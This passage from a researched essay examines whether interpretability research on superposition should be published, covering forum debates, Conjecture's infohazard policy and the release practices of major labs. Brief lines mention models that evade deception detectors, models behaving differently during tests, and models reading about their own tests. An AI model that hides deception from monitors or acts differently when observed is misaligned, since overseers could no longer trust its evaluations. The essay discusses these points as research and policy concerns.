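The next large release doesn't help separate the motives either. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for producing attribution graphs, which show some of the internal steps a model took to reach a particular output. Participants in an Anthropic fellowship programme led the project with Decode Research, an outside group that built the web interface. Users can enter a prompt, trace how features influence one another and the output, and then change a feature's strength to see whether the output changes as expected.

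Anthropic said it was releasing the software so that anyone could build on its research, and hoped to make it easier for the wider community to study language models. It also pointed out that understanding of AI lagged far behind progress in capabilities, but didn't say whether the tools might contribute to that progress. One might have expected it to, because attribution graphs show how features produce other features, which brings them closer than a sparse autoencoder to the fundamental insight that worried Hobbhahn and Chan. The graphs are still far from such an insight. Each one covers a single prompt and reveals only part of the computation, and a collection of them wouldn't be enough to let anyone run a model with less compute.

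The release did little to weaken Anthropic's commercial position. The software works with models whose weights are public, and Anthropic demonstrated it on two small ones, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. The Gemma graphs use components from a separate project, Gemma Scope. Outsiders got a method they could use on other companies' open models but learned nothing new about Claude's weights. A company concerned only with safety might have made the same choice, and so might one that wanted to appear generous without giving much away.

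### The dispute over unpublished safety research

In 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about the conduct of AI companies, complained on the same forum that Anthropic had not committed to publishing its safety research. Anthropic had a very large safety team but, by his count, had published only about five papers that year, plus a report on evaluations. He concluded that it probably had a lot of unpublished work. His impression was that this included research on supervising models too capable for people to check directly, making models resistant to attack, and preventing misuse while a model is running.

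Stein-Perlman thought this was consistent with a company prioritizing winning the race to advanced AI over helping every developer become safer. He was baffled by the silence about research that had no commercial value. He suggested that Anthropic publish almost all of the research, including work closely tied to products, so that other companies could copy its practices. He added that in some cases Anthropic could get most of the benefit by sharing methods privately with other developers.

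Stein-Perlman had looked for a firm commitment and found mostly remarks from podcasts. He quoted Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, as saying "we publish our safety research", Olah as saying that the company didn't want to hoard safety knowledge, and another co-founder, Nick Joseph, as saying that it gave as much detail as it could so that others could reproduce the work. These quotations are second-hand, and Stein-Perlman didn't treat them as a policy. He thought Joseph's claim was probably false, but didn't hold it against Joseph much because it was only a podcast.

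Stein-Perlman also reread Olah's 2023 reply, which said that Anthropic weighs safety benefit against capability risk before a release. He interprets this to mean that a favourable balance is necessary for publication, but that Anthropic hasn't committed to publishing everything that has one. Olah's wording supports this interpretation, since a company could follow his procedure, conclude that a paper would do more good than harm, and still keep it private for commercial reasons or because nobody had time to finish it.

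The evidence that Anthropic was deliberately withholding research was much weaker. A count of published papers is little guide to how many others were ready, and one commenter suggested that good research takes a long time. Others pointed out that some safety findings are themselves dangerous, such as the best ways to trick a model into explaining how to breed resistant bacteria. Research on defences can also show attackers where the weaknesses are.

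Another commenter gave a more mundane explanation, which they described as hearsay, that Anthropic had too few people with enough context and discretion to assess work that was "probably fine to publish" but still needed some of a busy person's time. This fits the procedure Olah described, because if no area has blanket clearance, someone has to look at each paper. A backlog would then delay harmless research as well as risky research. The commenter accepted the explanation but wanted Anthropic to fix the problem, and wouldn't have been surprised if the delays were worse where the company would lose a competitive advantage by publishing. One reply suggested that Anthropic should decide what to do with such work instead of letting it sit, or have more of its researchers choose topics that were safe to share.

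Raymond Arnold gave a 17 per cent chance that in four years he would think Anthropic had obviously been holding back alignment research to win the AI race. His estimate was that low partly because he expected the facts to remain unclear.

Stein-Perlman did not suspect Anthropic of withholding interpretability research. The company had published its long study of Claude 3 Sonnet in May of the same year. The dispute is a reason to doubt that Anthropic publishes all its useful safety research, but it isn't direct evidence that the company has withheld results on superposition. One commenter thought Anthropic had some excuse for caution because its earlier interpretability work had helped others advance capabilities.

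### Amodei's appeal to competitors

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged his rivals Google DeepMind and OpenAI, along with academics and independent researchers, to do more interpretability research. His main worry was that researchers would learn to understand models too late. He was willing to bet that they would have a reliable way to diagnose problems inside advanced models within five to ten years, but he thought extremely powerful AI might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He described this as a race between interpretability and model intelligence.

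Amodei says that accelerating interpretability is a good idea in its own right, and that it and the two government policies he recommends with it have "few meaningful downsides". He doesn't discuss the risk that interpretability research might speed up capabilities, or how researchers should decide what to publish. His position is much more relaxed than Olah's statement that no area is automatically safe to publish, but the two are compatible, because a field can be worth expanding even if a few of its results would be better kept private.

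Amodei's description of a race between interpretability and powerful AI suggests a way to weigh those results, though he doesn't spell it out. Suppose publishing a result would bring reliable interpretability forward by $s$ months and very powerful AI forward by $t$ months. Publication would then change the time available to use interpretability before powerful AI arrives by $s - t$ months, or shorten the delay by the same amount if interpretability was going to arrive second. It helps when $s$ is larger than $t$. For example, a result that speeds up interpretability by six months and powerful AI by one month would gain five months. Amodei's confidence amounts to an assumption that $t$ is small for most interpretability work, and he offers no estimate of it.

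He was more explicit about money, writing that Anthropic would try to use interpretability commercially to create "a unique advantage", especially in industries that place a high value on explaining decisions. He mentioned mortgage assessments, where the law can require an explanation and a model that nobody understands may be unusable. He said competitors who didn't like this should invest in interpretability too. Selling models to more industries would be an intended result of the research, so it isn't a capability externality in the sense used here.

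This gives Anthropic a commercial motive, separate from safety, to keep some interpretability work private, since an advantage stays unique only while competitors lack it. Amodei may have meant that the advantage would come from applying published methods to Claude more skillfully than others could, in which case Anthropic could share its findings and still profit. He neither says that the company will withhold anything nor promises to share commercially valuable findings, and his appeal to competitors is persuasive partly because they can't count on receiving them.

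Amodei asked governments to require companies to disclose their safety and security practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He thought this would let companies learn from one another and show who was behaving responsibly. Outsiders would learn what Anthropic does with its interpretability tools, but the company wouldn't have to publish the research behind them or explain why it had held a paper back.

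When Templeton and colleagues reissued their Claude 3 Sonnet paper in May 2026, they kept the sentence about safety and competitive reasons and the reference to Anthropic's 2023 essay. The essay was still on Anthropic's website after the company announced Claude Opus 5 that July, and it still said that Anthropic generally doesn't publish capabilities research. This is only weak evidence that the policy hasn't changed, because a company can leave an old statement online or reprint an old paper without considering whether it still describes what the company does.

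## Is publishing superposition research worth the risk?

Anthropic has said little about how it weighs safety against capabilities, but other researchers have debated the question in public. Much of that debate took place in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, which Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2023, and in the comments on it. At the time, some people in AI safety were worried about H3, a new architecture whose designers had drawn on interpretability research. In a comment on the forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023), someone who appears to be Chan gives that worry as one reason for writing the April post.

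Hobbhahn and Chan began with the reasons to publish. Alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend, is probably too hard for one group to solve, and researchers can't build on work they can't see. Publication helps newcomers, gives researchers credentials for jobs and grants, and makes academics aware that the field exists. Researchers who expect strangers to read a paper also check it more carefully. Hobbhahn and Chan concluded that publishing is good unless it advances capabilities more than alignment, which is often hard to predict.

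They also collected opinions from five people. Neel Nanda, Stephen Casper and Lucius Bushnaq do interpretability research, Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and the fifth chose to be named only as Richard. All five came from the alignment community, so their answers are weak evidence of what machine learning researchers in general think. The five also answered before the first of the main autoencoder papers appeared that September.

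### Nanda's case for studying superposition

Of the five, only Nanda mentioned superposition. He thought understanding it better was one of the biggest open problems in mechanistic interpretability and "well worth the capabilities externalities". He was less sure about basic science that uses interpretability to answer fundamental questions about deep learning, which he found "more confusing", though he guessed that most of it was harmless. His example was his own study of grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training data suddenly learns the general rule. He would have been surprised if the study had been directly useful for capabilities.

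Nanda didn't estimate the externalities, so his verdict depends mostly on how much good he expected from the research. He thought that getting good at interpretability was crucial for alignment, and that researchers weren't very good at it yet. He thought the question to ask about a result was whether it would directly help a capabilities researcher without also improving anyone's understanding of models. Dictionary learning does fairly well on this test, because a list of features helps people understand a model but doesn't give a developer the design for a cheaper one.

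Nanda deliberately left indirect effects out of the test. He thought it was too hard to predict who might later build on a fundamental insight, and that trying would paralyse researchers. Hobbhahn and Chan took indirect effects more seriously. They thought foundational insights were riskier than methods for detecting something in a model, because an insight can lead to a new architecture or a new way of training. They gave superposition as an example of a subject where a breakthrough might make transformers much cheaper.

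Nanda was right that researchers can rarely foresee how a paper might lead to a new architecture. Superposition is a partial exception, because Elhage and colleagues discussed mixture-of-experts models in their 2022 paper. A researcher could therefore consider the risk of that one use without imagining all the others.

Hobbhahn and Chan also asked whether a breakthrough might be welcome even if it reduced the compute transformers needed, as long as it also made them easier to interpret. Such models could be better than ones that reached the same capabilities through scale and trial and error, which would be as opaque as before. But they expected developers to quickly modify the new designs in ways that made them less interpretable. A commenter raised a similar problem, that people could understand every component of an advanced AI and still not understand the AI as a whole.

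One technical reason to share this doubt is that training can itself favour neurons that mix features, as Bricken and colleagues found. A developer who cares only about performance would have no reason to prevent that.

### Do safety and capabilities rise together?

Most people in the discussion agreed that interpretability had done little to advance capabilities so far. They disagreed about why, which affects what they should expect if researchers come to understand superposition much better.

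Bushnaq thought interpretability had been harmless because it was still very weak. He thought proper alignment would require far more understanding, probably enough to write a C program by hand that performed about as well as OpenAI's language model GPT-2, without any training. Someone who knew that much could probably also build much more capable models. Developers had found current architectures mostly by guesswork, and Bushnaq saw little sign that these were close to the best that the hardware and data allowed. He wanted researchers to agree on ways of sharing sensitive results before they had any, because working this out later would use up valuable time.

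One commenter similarly argued that the knowledge needed to build strong AI and the knowledge needed to control it are "all one tech tree", just as quantum mechanics doesn't divide into one part for reactors and another for bombs. The commenter's example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. In the commenter's view, a tool that let someone rewrite AlphaGo's algorithm by hand would also do a lot to advance AI capabilities, while a tool that couldn't do anything like that would be quite safe but wouldn't help much with alignment.

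Hobbhahn and Chan held a milder version of this view, in which the effects on safety and on capabilities are probably proportional. If that were exactly true, it would undermine their advice to treat projects differently. Suppose every unit of safety progress brings $c$ units of capability progress, and each of those does $h$ units of harm. A paper that contributes $S$ units of safety then has a net value of

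$$S - chS = S(1 - ch).$$

Whether this is positive depends only on $c$ and $h$, so researchers should publish either every paper or none. Reviewing papers one at a time makes sense only if $c$ varies between them.

The commenter with the AlphaGo example accepted that some insights might help one side a bit more than the other, but doubted that anyone could identify them in advance. The commenter expected that the field would often find out only years after publication. Nanda also thought that research's value for alignment and its value for capabilities were correlated. He was interested in whether some research directions advance capabilities much more than alignment.

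Casper gave a reason to think that the ratio does vary. Many techniques that make a network more interpretable also make it worse at its task. His examples included dividing a network into modules, compressing it, and forcing its information through a narrow bottleneck. He mentioned model editing and some architectures as exceptions. He thought it might be especially important to publish techniques that involve this trade-off, presumably because they offer little to a developer who only wants performance.

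Casper's examples don't contradict Bushnaq, because Casper was describing changes to a model and Bushnaq was worried about what people would learn. A change can make one model worse and still teach researchers how to build a better one. Removing superposition made Elhage and colleagues' toy model worse, as Casper would expect. But the same research led them to consider models that skip inactive neurons, which is closer to the kind of insight Bushnaq had in mind. Casper's observation is therefore better evidence about whether developers will adopt interpretable models than about whether they can learn from the research.

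Bushnaq's argument also has a weak point in assuming that deep understanding would lead to large improvements that developers would otherwise make much later or not at all. Developers have made most of their progress without such understanding. If trial and error keeps working, a full account of superposition might mainly explain designs they have already found. Casper suspected that much mechanistic interpretability wouldn't matter to engineers, for either safety or capabilities. He pointed out that RLHF was already changing the world, and that people had only just begun to debate whether it had done more good than harm.

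### How reassuring is a harmless record?

Another commenter thought that restricting interpretability research would require a strong argument that it particularly advances capabilities, and that the evidence so far didn't support one. Richard thought publishing almost all mechanistic interpretability work was straightforwardly good, and that people in AI safety had much bigger things to worry about. By default, he assumed that people who objected were following a moral rule against contributing to capabilities more than they were estimating the consequences.

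Hobbhahn and Chan partly answered this in their post. They thought a small number of research findings have most of the impact. A researcher who has published five minor results without causing harm therefore shouldn't conclude that a major one will also go well.

A short record of publishing without harm proves little. Suppose one interpretability paper in a hundred leads to a large gain in capabilities. Five papers would all be harmless 95 per cent of the time, and 50 papers about 60 per cent of the time. Even after 50 harmless papers, researchers couldn't rule out a rate of one in 20 at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

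Even this calculation probably overstates how informative the record is, because it assumes that future papers carry the same risk as past ones. If Bushnaq was right that interpretability had been harmless because it was weak, the old papers are poor evidence of what a stronger field would produce. Harm had also had little time to appear, since *Toy Models of Superposition* was only seven months old when Hobbhahn and Chan wrote their post.

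The same reasoning applies to benefits, as Hobbhahn and Chan acknowledged. A breakthrough on superposition could greatly improve researchers' understanding of language models and reduce costs, and withholding it might mean losing the most useful safety result in years. Heavy tails therefore don't favour either publishing or withholding. They do suggest that researchers should be most cautious about the rare foundational result, especially since nobody can take back a paper once others have read it.

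In the comments, one participant imagined a tool that could explain every circuit in a network in easily understood terms, and asked whether others would publish it. Someone replied that the answer was unclear but that the case wasn't central, because the main benefit of publishing was to speed up interpretability research, and this tool would basically have finished that research. A complete solution to superposition would go a long way towards such a tool. The argument that publishing speeds up research is therefore strongest for intermediate results, and gets weaker as researchers approach a complete solution.

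Nanda and Casper thought researchers should mostly avoid this dilemma by choosing different projects. Nanda thought that if publishing a project would do net harm, the researcher would probably have done better to pick something more clearly useful for alignment. Casper also thought it was often better not to work on something too risky to publish, and wanted anyone who did such work to have no financial stake in the results.

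This advice is hard to apply to superposition. A researcher starting a project can't know whether it will produce a catalogue of features or a more efficient architecture, and Nanda conceded that net harm can be difficult to predict. Casper's condition would also exclude Anthropic's work on superposition, because the company sells access to its models.

### A small field with many outside readers

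The commenter who asked for a strong argument also argued that, because so few people worked on interpretability and so many on capabilities, publishing an interpretability result ought to improve the balance between the two.

Suppose that 100 people work on interpretability and 10,000 on capabilities, and that a paper saves each group ten person-years of work. The paper moves interpretability forward by a tenth of a year (about five weeks) and capabilities by a thousandth of a year (about nine hours). These numbers are invented, but any large difference in size between the two fields gives a similar result.

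The calculation fails if everyone can benefit from the same finding. A paper that saved each of the 10,000 capabilities researchers five weeks would move both fields forward equally, regardless of their size. The calculation probably holds for advice on training autoencoders, because few capabilities researchers need it, but it would fail for a design that made transformers cheaper, because almost every developer could use it.

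James Payor, another commenter, thought the larger number of capabilities researchers was a reason not to publish. He argued that whole classes of interpretability work, if successful, would make architectures easier to improve. Improving capabilities also seemed easier to him than understanding them, and it attracted more people and stronger incentives. Hobbhahn and Chan likewise expected most readers of a widely circulated paper to care more about capabilities than about alignment.

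Payor applied this to the transformer circuits work, Anthropic's research on how transformers compute their outputs. He called it great and was glad to have read it, but expected it had been "pretty harmful to publish". When someone replied that such work could inspire many talented people to do interpretability research, Payor answered that it could also inspire people to design new architectures, and gave Hyena as an example. He acknowledged that not much had happened yet in either direction, so his judgment was largely a prediction. *Toy Models of Superposition* belongs to the same line of research, though Payor didn't single it out.

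Payor also described a more general pattern. Interpretability researchers try to gain some slack by understanding a network better than they strictly need to, but then someone uses that understanding to design a more complicated network, and the slack disappears. If he was right, publishing could teach researchers more without ever bringing them closer to understanding the latest models. He admitted that his examples weren't very good, and the pattern would be hard to test because developers also make networks more complicated for reasons unrelated to interpretability.

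Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, also assumed that most potential readers weren't motivated by alignment, but reached the opposite conclusion. He argued that academics will publish something anyway, and that his own colleagues were already producing many papers that people on the forum might call capabilities research. If he persuaded some of them to try interpretability, they would do it because it was interesting or prestigious, and would tend to choose topics useful for both safety and capabilities. He still thought this would be an improvement. He didn't expect alignment research to speed up by the several orders of magnitude he had in mind unless it recruited many academics and students.

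Payor and Murfet could both be right about different recruits. Someone who moves from ordinary capabilities research to interpretability probably does less harm than before, even if some of the new work has other uses, but a recruit who would otherwise have worked on an unrelated part of mathematics might do more harm. Payor was also suspicious of the prestige that attracts academics, because he expected people who work on capabilities to give the most recognition to research that helped them.

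Nanda shared some of this concern about prestige but still wanted a large field with many academics in it. He accepted that some of them would be excited about advancing capabilities, and called "do no harm" an unrealistically high standard. He hoped researchers would admire work for what it taught them about models, and said he would be sad if making models better became the way to gain status in the field. In another forum discussion, he was less certain about the value of reaching machine learning researchers in general. He thought posting preprints took little effort, but submitting to conferences was not obviously worth it. He also thought Anthropic was probably right not to try. His reason was that little of the wider community's work seemed relevant to interpretability.

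The pro-publication commenter also argued that people who have decided not to work specifically on capabilities probably needn't worry about the side effects of their research, because improving models is hard even for the many people who try. Another participant objected that Anthropic, then the largest publisher of interpretability research, hadn't made that decision as a company, and suspected that its interpretability team was under pressure to produce work that would excite colleagues building better models. Others thought the team probably chose its own research directions, but neither side cited evidence from inside the company.

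### What would secrecy cost?

Keeping results private also slows interpretability research, and how much it does so depends on how the field makes progress. One commenter quoted a forum writer called 1a3orn, who thought people underestimated the slowdown because they imagined interpretability as a theoretical problem that one big insight might solve. A small group could perhaps keep such an insight private without much harm. But interpretability researchers also make tools, and tools improve when thousands of people use them, complain about them and make small changes. 1a3orn's examples were cars, guns and PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks.

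1a3orn thought that open tools would probably advance capabilities, but would still prefer a world where capabilities were six months further ahead in five years and everyone could easily examine the inside of their models to a world without the tools or the acceleration. That would mean capabilities advancing 10 per cent faster. Another participant, who was more worried about publishing, also guessed that publishing norms could change the speed of capabilities research by about 10 per cent, and thought this could raise or lower the chance of human extinction by between 0.1 and 1 per cent, depending on how dangerous one thinks AI is.

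Both figures are guesses, but they suggest that people can roughly agree on the amount of acceleration and still disagree about whether to accept it. 1a3orn's comparison also overstates the harm of secrecy because it compares open tools with no tools. Researchers who kept their work private would still make some, though probably fewer and worse ones.

Research on superposition advances in both of the ways 1a3orn described. Sparse autoencoders have improved through many small changes, such as new ways of keeping the code sparse, and outsiders have found problems with them. A closed group might have thought much later, or not at all, of criticism like the control experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, which used barely trained autoencoders. A practical architecture without superposition would be more like one big insight. Secrecy would probably hinder safety researchers less in that case,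 and this is also the result that other developers could use most directly to cut costs.

Secrecy could also affect what people outside the field believe, partly because they can't be persuaded by results they never see. One commenter worried that outsiders would assume the worst of a field that went quiet, and that potential researchers would lose interest. Another pointed out that interpretability might settle some disagreements about how hard alignment is, even if it didn't make alignment easier, and that this could help with AI governance. Murfet gave an example of such evidence in a separate comment. He wrote that many intelligent sceptics doubted that AI models did anything like reasoning, and he considered Anthropic's research on induction heads nontrivial evidence that they did.

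Publishing carries risks besides faster capabilities, though Hobbhahn and Chan considered them much less important. If researchers publish a method for detecting deception, developers might train their models until the method no longer finds any, even though forms of deception that nobody had thought of remain. Interpretability results could also add to excitement about AI, and future models might read about how people test them. The first risk is relevant to dictionary learning, because one reason to find a model's features is to watch for those related to deception.

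Soares made the main case for closed research in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). He encouraged researchers to keep their work closed to the extent that it gave them an understanding of AI that could significantly advance capabilities. He admitted that this has real drawbacks for research. He also granted that publishing could in principle improve the chances of a good outcome even if it made powerful AI arrive sooner, but he suspected that it wouldn't in practice.

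In his reply to Hobbhahn and Chan, Soares wrote that if he had magical powers of coordination, he would create a large interpretability community whose members shared their research freely with one another but not with the rest of the world. They would also promise not to use it to advance capabilities until humanity understood intelligence well enough to do so wisely. Without such powers, secrecy is harder on independent researchers, who may have nobody suitable to tell about a private result, than on researchers at large companies, who can discuss it with colleagues. By secrecy, Payor mostly meant keeping results within a single research group, and had no better answer for independent researchers or small organisations.

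Soares favored secrecy only for research that could significantly advance capabilities. He thought that anyone campaigning for closed research should focus on open capabilities work long before turning to interpretability. Richard would probably have agreed with those priorities, but he saw little reason for interpretability researchers to hold anything back in the meantime, while Soares thought they should keep an important enough insight private.

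### Changes since 2023

Several participants continued to publish. In January 2025, Nanda, Casper, Bushnaq and Murfet joined Sharkey and others in publishing a review of the field's open problems. Bushnaq may still have held his earlier view that interpretability was harmless as long as it remained weak, since a long list of unsolved problems is consistent with its still being weak. But anyone can use a public list like this to choose what to work on, including people who care mainly about capabilities.

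Some researchers see an effect on capabilities as a point in the field's favour. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford University blog post, responds to the complaint that interpretability hadn't produced major innovations. It cites a 2013 study in which Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to trace an image classifier's outputs to parts of its input, and used it to find a classifier with record performance. It also cites H3, the architecture that had worried safety researchers. The blogger and those researchers could agree about what happened and still disagree about whether it was good. The post also gives some support to Payor's warning about prestige, because researchers who have to defend their field's usefulness have a reason to advertise the improvements it makes to models.

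Nanda's views have changed more clearly. In 2025, he disputed the claim that interpretability offers a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards for powerful AI, and the stronger claim that it is the only such path. He had once believed both, and Amodei had just made a similar argument. Nanda's new position lowers the expected safety benefit of superposition research, which was his main reason in 2023 for thinking it worth the risk. If the risk stayed the same, the case for publishing would be weaker. But if Bushnaq was right that the benefit and the risk both depend on how well people understand models, methods too weak to provide reliable safeguards might also be too weak to advance capabilities much.

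Nanda later argued for "pragmatic interpretability", which focuses more on practical problems, such as stopping models from behaving differently during tests. One forum commenter thanked him for announcing the change, since most people change direction quietly. Another worried that researchers were giving up on discovering something fundamental about intelligence, and considered mechanistic interpretability one of only about two areas of AI safety that seemed robustly good.

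With less basic research, people could be less likely to discover the kind of insight into transformers that Hobbhahn and Chan thought could make them much cheaper. But this change could also increase the risk of publishing, because practical research produces methods for changing how models behave, which developers may find easier to use than basic findings. In 2023, for example, Nanda described using interpretability to improve RLHF as something that "easily boosts capabilities and alignment".

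## What rules for releasing results have been proposed or used?

A usable rule for releasing results has to specify who decides, what test they apply, and who sees the result afterwards. Some of the rules people proposed in 2022 and 2023 leave nearly all of this to the individual researcher, while the startup Conjecture wrote a procedure for a whole company.

### Hobbhahn and Chan's release ladder

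In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan recommended "differential publishing", which means choosing who sees each result by weighing how much it could help alignment against how much it could help capabilities. They listed four ways to release a result, ordered from fewest readers to most.

1. Send a private document to a small circle of people who would benefit from it and whom the author trusts to keep it confidential. The circle usually leaves out newcomers to the field.
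2. Post it on LessWrong or its sister site, the Alignment Forum. Anyone can read these, but Hobbhahn and Chan thought that no other public venue had such a high proportion of readers who care about alignment.
3. Put a paper on the preprint server arXiv, since academics rarely count a blog post as research.
4. Submit the paper to a conference, which brings academic reputation and a wider, more mixed readership.

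Authors can't rely on a result staying within the audience they first share it with. Nanda's study of grokking circulated widely among academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral.

The author decides how widely to share a result. Hobbhahn and Chan suggested first considering what a larger audience would add. Most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a fairly small group of researchers working on similar topics. The other benefits are either vaguer, such as building a community, or more personal, such as citations.

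The author then considers the kind of finding. Foundational insights carry the most risk. Detection methods carry less, and Hobbhahn and Chan's example was probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to check whether a model's activations contain a given piece of information. Further evidence for a known finding, such as another circuit, carries very little. Authors who are unsure should ask someone more senior. People doing a first project without a mentor shouldn't worry much, because they are very unlikely to discover anything dangerous.

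Hobbhahn and Chan didn't say how widely each kind of finding should be shared. They wanted risky work to circulate "initially" among trusted people only, so they presumably expected some of it to be released later, but they gave no test for when. The person who makes that decision also gains citations if the work is published.

Sparse autoencoders are hard to place in this ranking. People use them to look for features in a model, which makes them similar to probes. But the discovery that such a simple network could recover features from superposition was arguably foundational when it was new, so an author might reasonably have been more cautious about publishing the first autoencoder paper than later ones.

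### Nanda's test

Nanda's question is quicker to apply. The researcher asks whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models, and publishes if the answer is no.

The second half of the question makes the test permissive, since a result that helps developers a lot will still pass if it also teaches something about models. The research on induction heads would pass because it taught people a lot about language models, yet Nanda cited it as an example of the direct effects that concerned him. He probably meant the question to catch the clearest cases, and he described it only as "worth thinking about". He also didn't say who, if anyone, should see a result that fails.

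### Soares's network

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares endorsed a network of people from different organisations, similar to the closed community he described to Hobbhahn and Chan. A researcher could discuss a sensitive result with members outside their own employer, all of whom would have committed not to use what they learned to advance the frontier of AI capabilities.

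In 2023, Soares didn't think interpretability researchers needed to keep their work private yet. He guessed that the field was not close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and that secrecy would hinder its growth. But he expected a field successful enough to matter strategically to start finding serious capability improvements before it had made AI safe, and thought its researchers would have to go private before then. He left that decision to the researchers, which is hard to put into practice because they would have to recognise the point before they reached it.

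Soares also didn't say who would admit members or deal with someone who broke the commitment. Other people suggested some of the missing details. Bushnaq proposed making it normal to use nondisclosure agreements that rely on honour and have no legal force. One commenter on Soares's post wanted central lists of trusted people and organisations, standard security levels for messages between them, and perhaps a forum that wasn't on the public internet. They accepted that this would make research less efficient, but thought that starting trials early might help some researchers collaborate more. Another commenter doubted that Soares's proposal was practical and thought the benefits of sharing still outweighed the dangers.

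### Conjecture's written policy

Conjecture, a London company founded in late 2021 to work on alignment, had already written down a more detailed system. Its chief executive, Connor Leahy, had previously helped run EleutherAI, an open-source research community where sensitive findings were difficult to contain. In a forum reply for Conjecture, he said he wanted people to share information deliberately because they can't take it back. Keeping work private by default gives researchers time to think, and they can still publish later.

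Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers only information that could speed up progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), and excludes anything that would merely embarrass the company. It has three levels of disclosure.

| Level | Who may know | What it takes to move to the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals named on a written list | Agreement from every project member and the coordinator |
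| Private | Stated groups, such as Conjecture and one other organisation | Agreement from every project member, and approval from a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | – |

When a project starts, its leader and an "infohazard coordinator" choose its secrecy level together. Anyone can ask for a project to be secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal. New technical or conceptual work should start as secret if it could conceivably advance AI capabilities.

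Every secret or private project has an access document that lists who knows about it and which details they may discuss more widely. To add someone to a secret project, a member talks to the project leader, then tells the rest of the team and gives them a chance to object. The coordinator settles any objection and can veto the addition even if nobody objects. Leahy was the first coordinator and had access to every secret and private project.

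Conjecture was considering four outside reviewers for the final step, from private to public: Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, all known for work on alignment. It was still contacting people when it posted the policy, and it asked readers for more suggestions.

Conjecture justified the short access lists with a probability calculation. If each person independently keeps every secret with probability $p$, then $n$ people all do so with probability $p^n$. For 30 people, this is 74 per cent when $p$ is 0.99, but 21 per cent when $p$ is 0.95. For a project team of five, it is 77 per cent even when $p$ is 0.95.

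Conjecture gave five examples of information that staff should presume to be hazardous. Three were code that could make networks train faster, a new technique that could do the same, and a specific new theory that leads to such techniques. The other two were any use by Conjecture of a published method to train networks faster, and any interest in doing so. Staff shouldn't tell outsiders about either, because this would draw attention to the method.

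These examples are the closest the policy comes to a test. It is much more precise about who decides than about how they should weigh safety against capabilities. The phrase "could conceivably lead to capabilities progress" would cover a lot of interpretability research if taken literally. Conjecture softened this by telling staff they could discuss an idea normally if it would help alignment and was very unlikely to improve capabilities.

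The system also depends heavily on one person. A busy coordinator could delay every request to add a collaborator. Staff who don't know what the secret projects are can't easily judge whether the company as a whole is advancing capabilities. The coordinator also decides whether a leak was intentional, and intentional leaks lead to dismissal. If the coordinator himself leaked information, another of Conjecture's founders would judge the case.

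Conjecture published the policy partly so that outsiders could hold it to account and partly because organisations with similar rules can talk to each other more freely. By June 2023, it reported that many others had expressed support but none had publicly committed to anything similar.

### The sparse autoencoder report

In December 2022, less than five months after posting the policy, Conjecture released *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge generated artificial activations from twice as many known features as dimensions, and found that a simple sparse autoencoder recovered the true directions almost completely. This still worked when the dictionary was up to eight times larger than necessary. The results on a small language model looked so different from those on the artificial data that the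 researchers couldn't tell whether they had found the right features.

The researchers said they released this unfinished work to get early feedback, to help others start extracting features as soon as possible, and to show that nothing more elaborate than this autoencoder was needed, at least on artificial data. They left out their code to reduce the effort of publishing interim results, and said that any final report would include it.

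None of these reasons concerns capabilities. The researchers did ask whether the project was worth continuing for the sake of safety, but because extracting features from the largest models might cost more than training them. For that reason, they found it increasingly attractive to build models without superposition. This approach is the most likely to make models cheaper to run, but they didn't discuss that possibility.

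The report doesn't mention the infohazard policy either, so readers can't tell whether the project was ever private or whether outside reviewers approved its release. A project that Conjecture had classed as public from the start wouldn't have needed the reviewers' approval.

In a later review of the post, Sharkey, who had by then left Conjecture, estimated that it had sped up progress in this area of interpretability by between 0.1 and 4 months. Cunningham's and Bricken's teams had used the method or a slight variation on it. Sharkey thought this partly vindicated Conjecture's earlier policy of publishing "quick, scrappy results", which some people had criticised. He was talking about speed and polish, not the rules on secrecy, and he didn't estimate any effect on capabilities.

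In June 2023, *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reported that outsiders had reproduced Conjecture's results on artificial data. It came with public code because the original code was proprietary. Sharkey had answered the replicators' questions, and Trenton Bricken had also reproduced the results at Anthropic. Other people had rebuilt the method from a detailed description within six months, which suggests that withholding code does little to contain an idea this simple.

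Sharkey also supervised the work by Cunningham and colleagues, which appeared as a preprint in 2023 and at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024. By then, sparse autoencoders had gone through all three public steps of Hobbhahn and Chan's ladder, although nobody involved is known to have followed it intentionally.

### Rules at the larger companies

Olah explained in 2023 that Anthropic considers each release separately and sends difficult cases to a formal review. As of October 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't appear to have published that much about how they decide which interpretability results to release.

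OpenAI's closest public statement to a rule for releasing results is in its 2018 charter. OpenAI wrote that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing in the future, while making it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards. Sparse autoencoder research could count as safety research, which OpenAI favoured sharing, but a finding that also made training cheaper would raise the safety and security concerns that OpenAI gave as reasons to publish less. The charter has no procedure for deciding whether to publish such a finding.

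More is known about Google DeepMind, mostly through the press. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had made it harder to publish research. It cited seven current and former scientists who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). A passage reproduced in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) mentions a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and says researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing.

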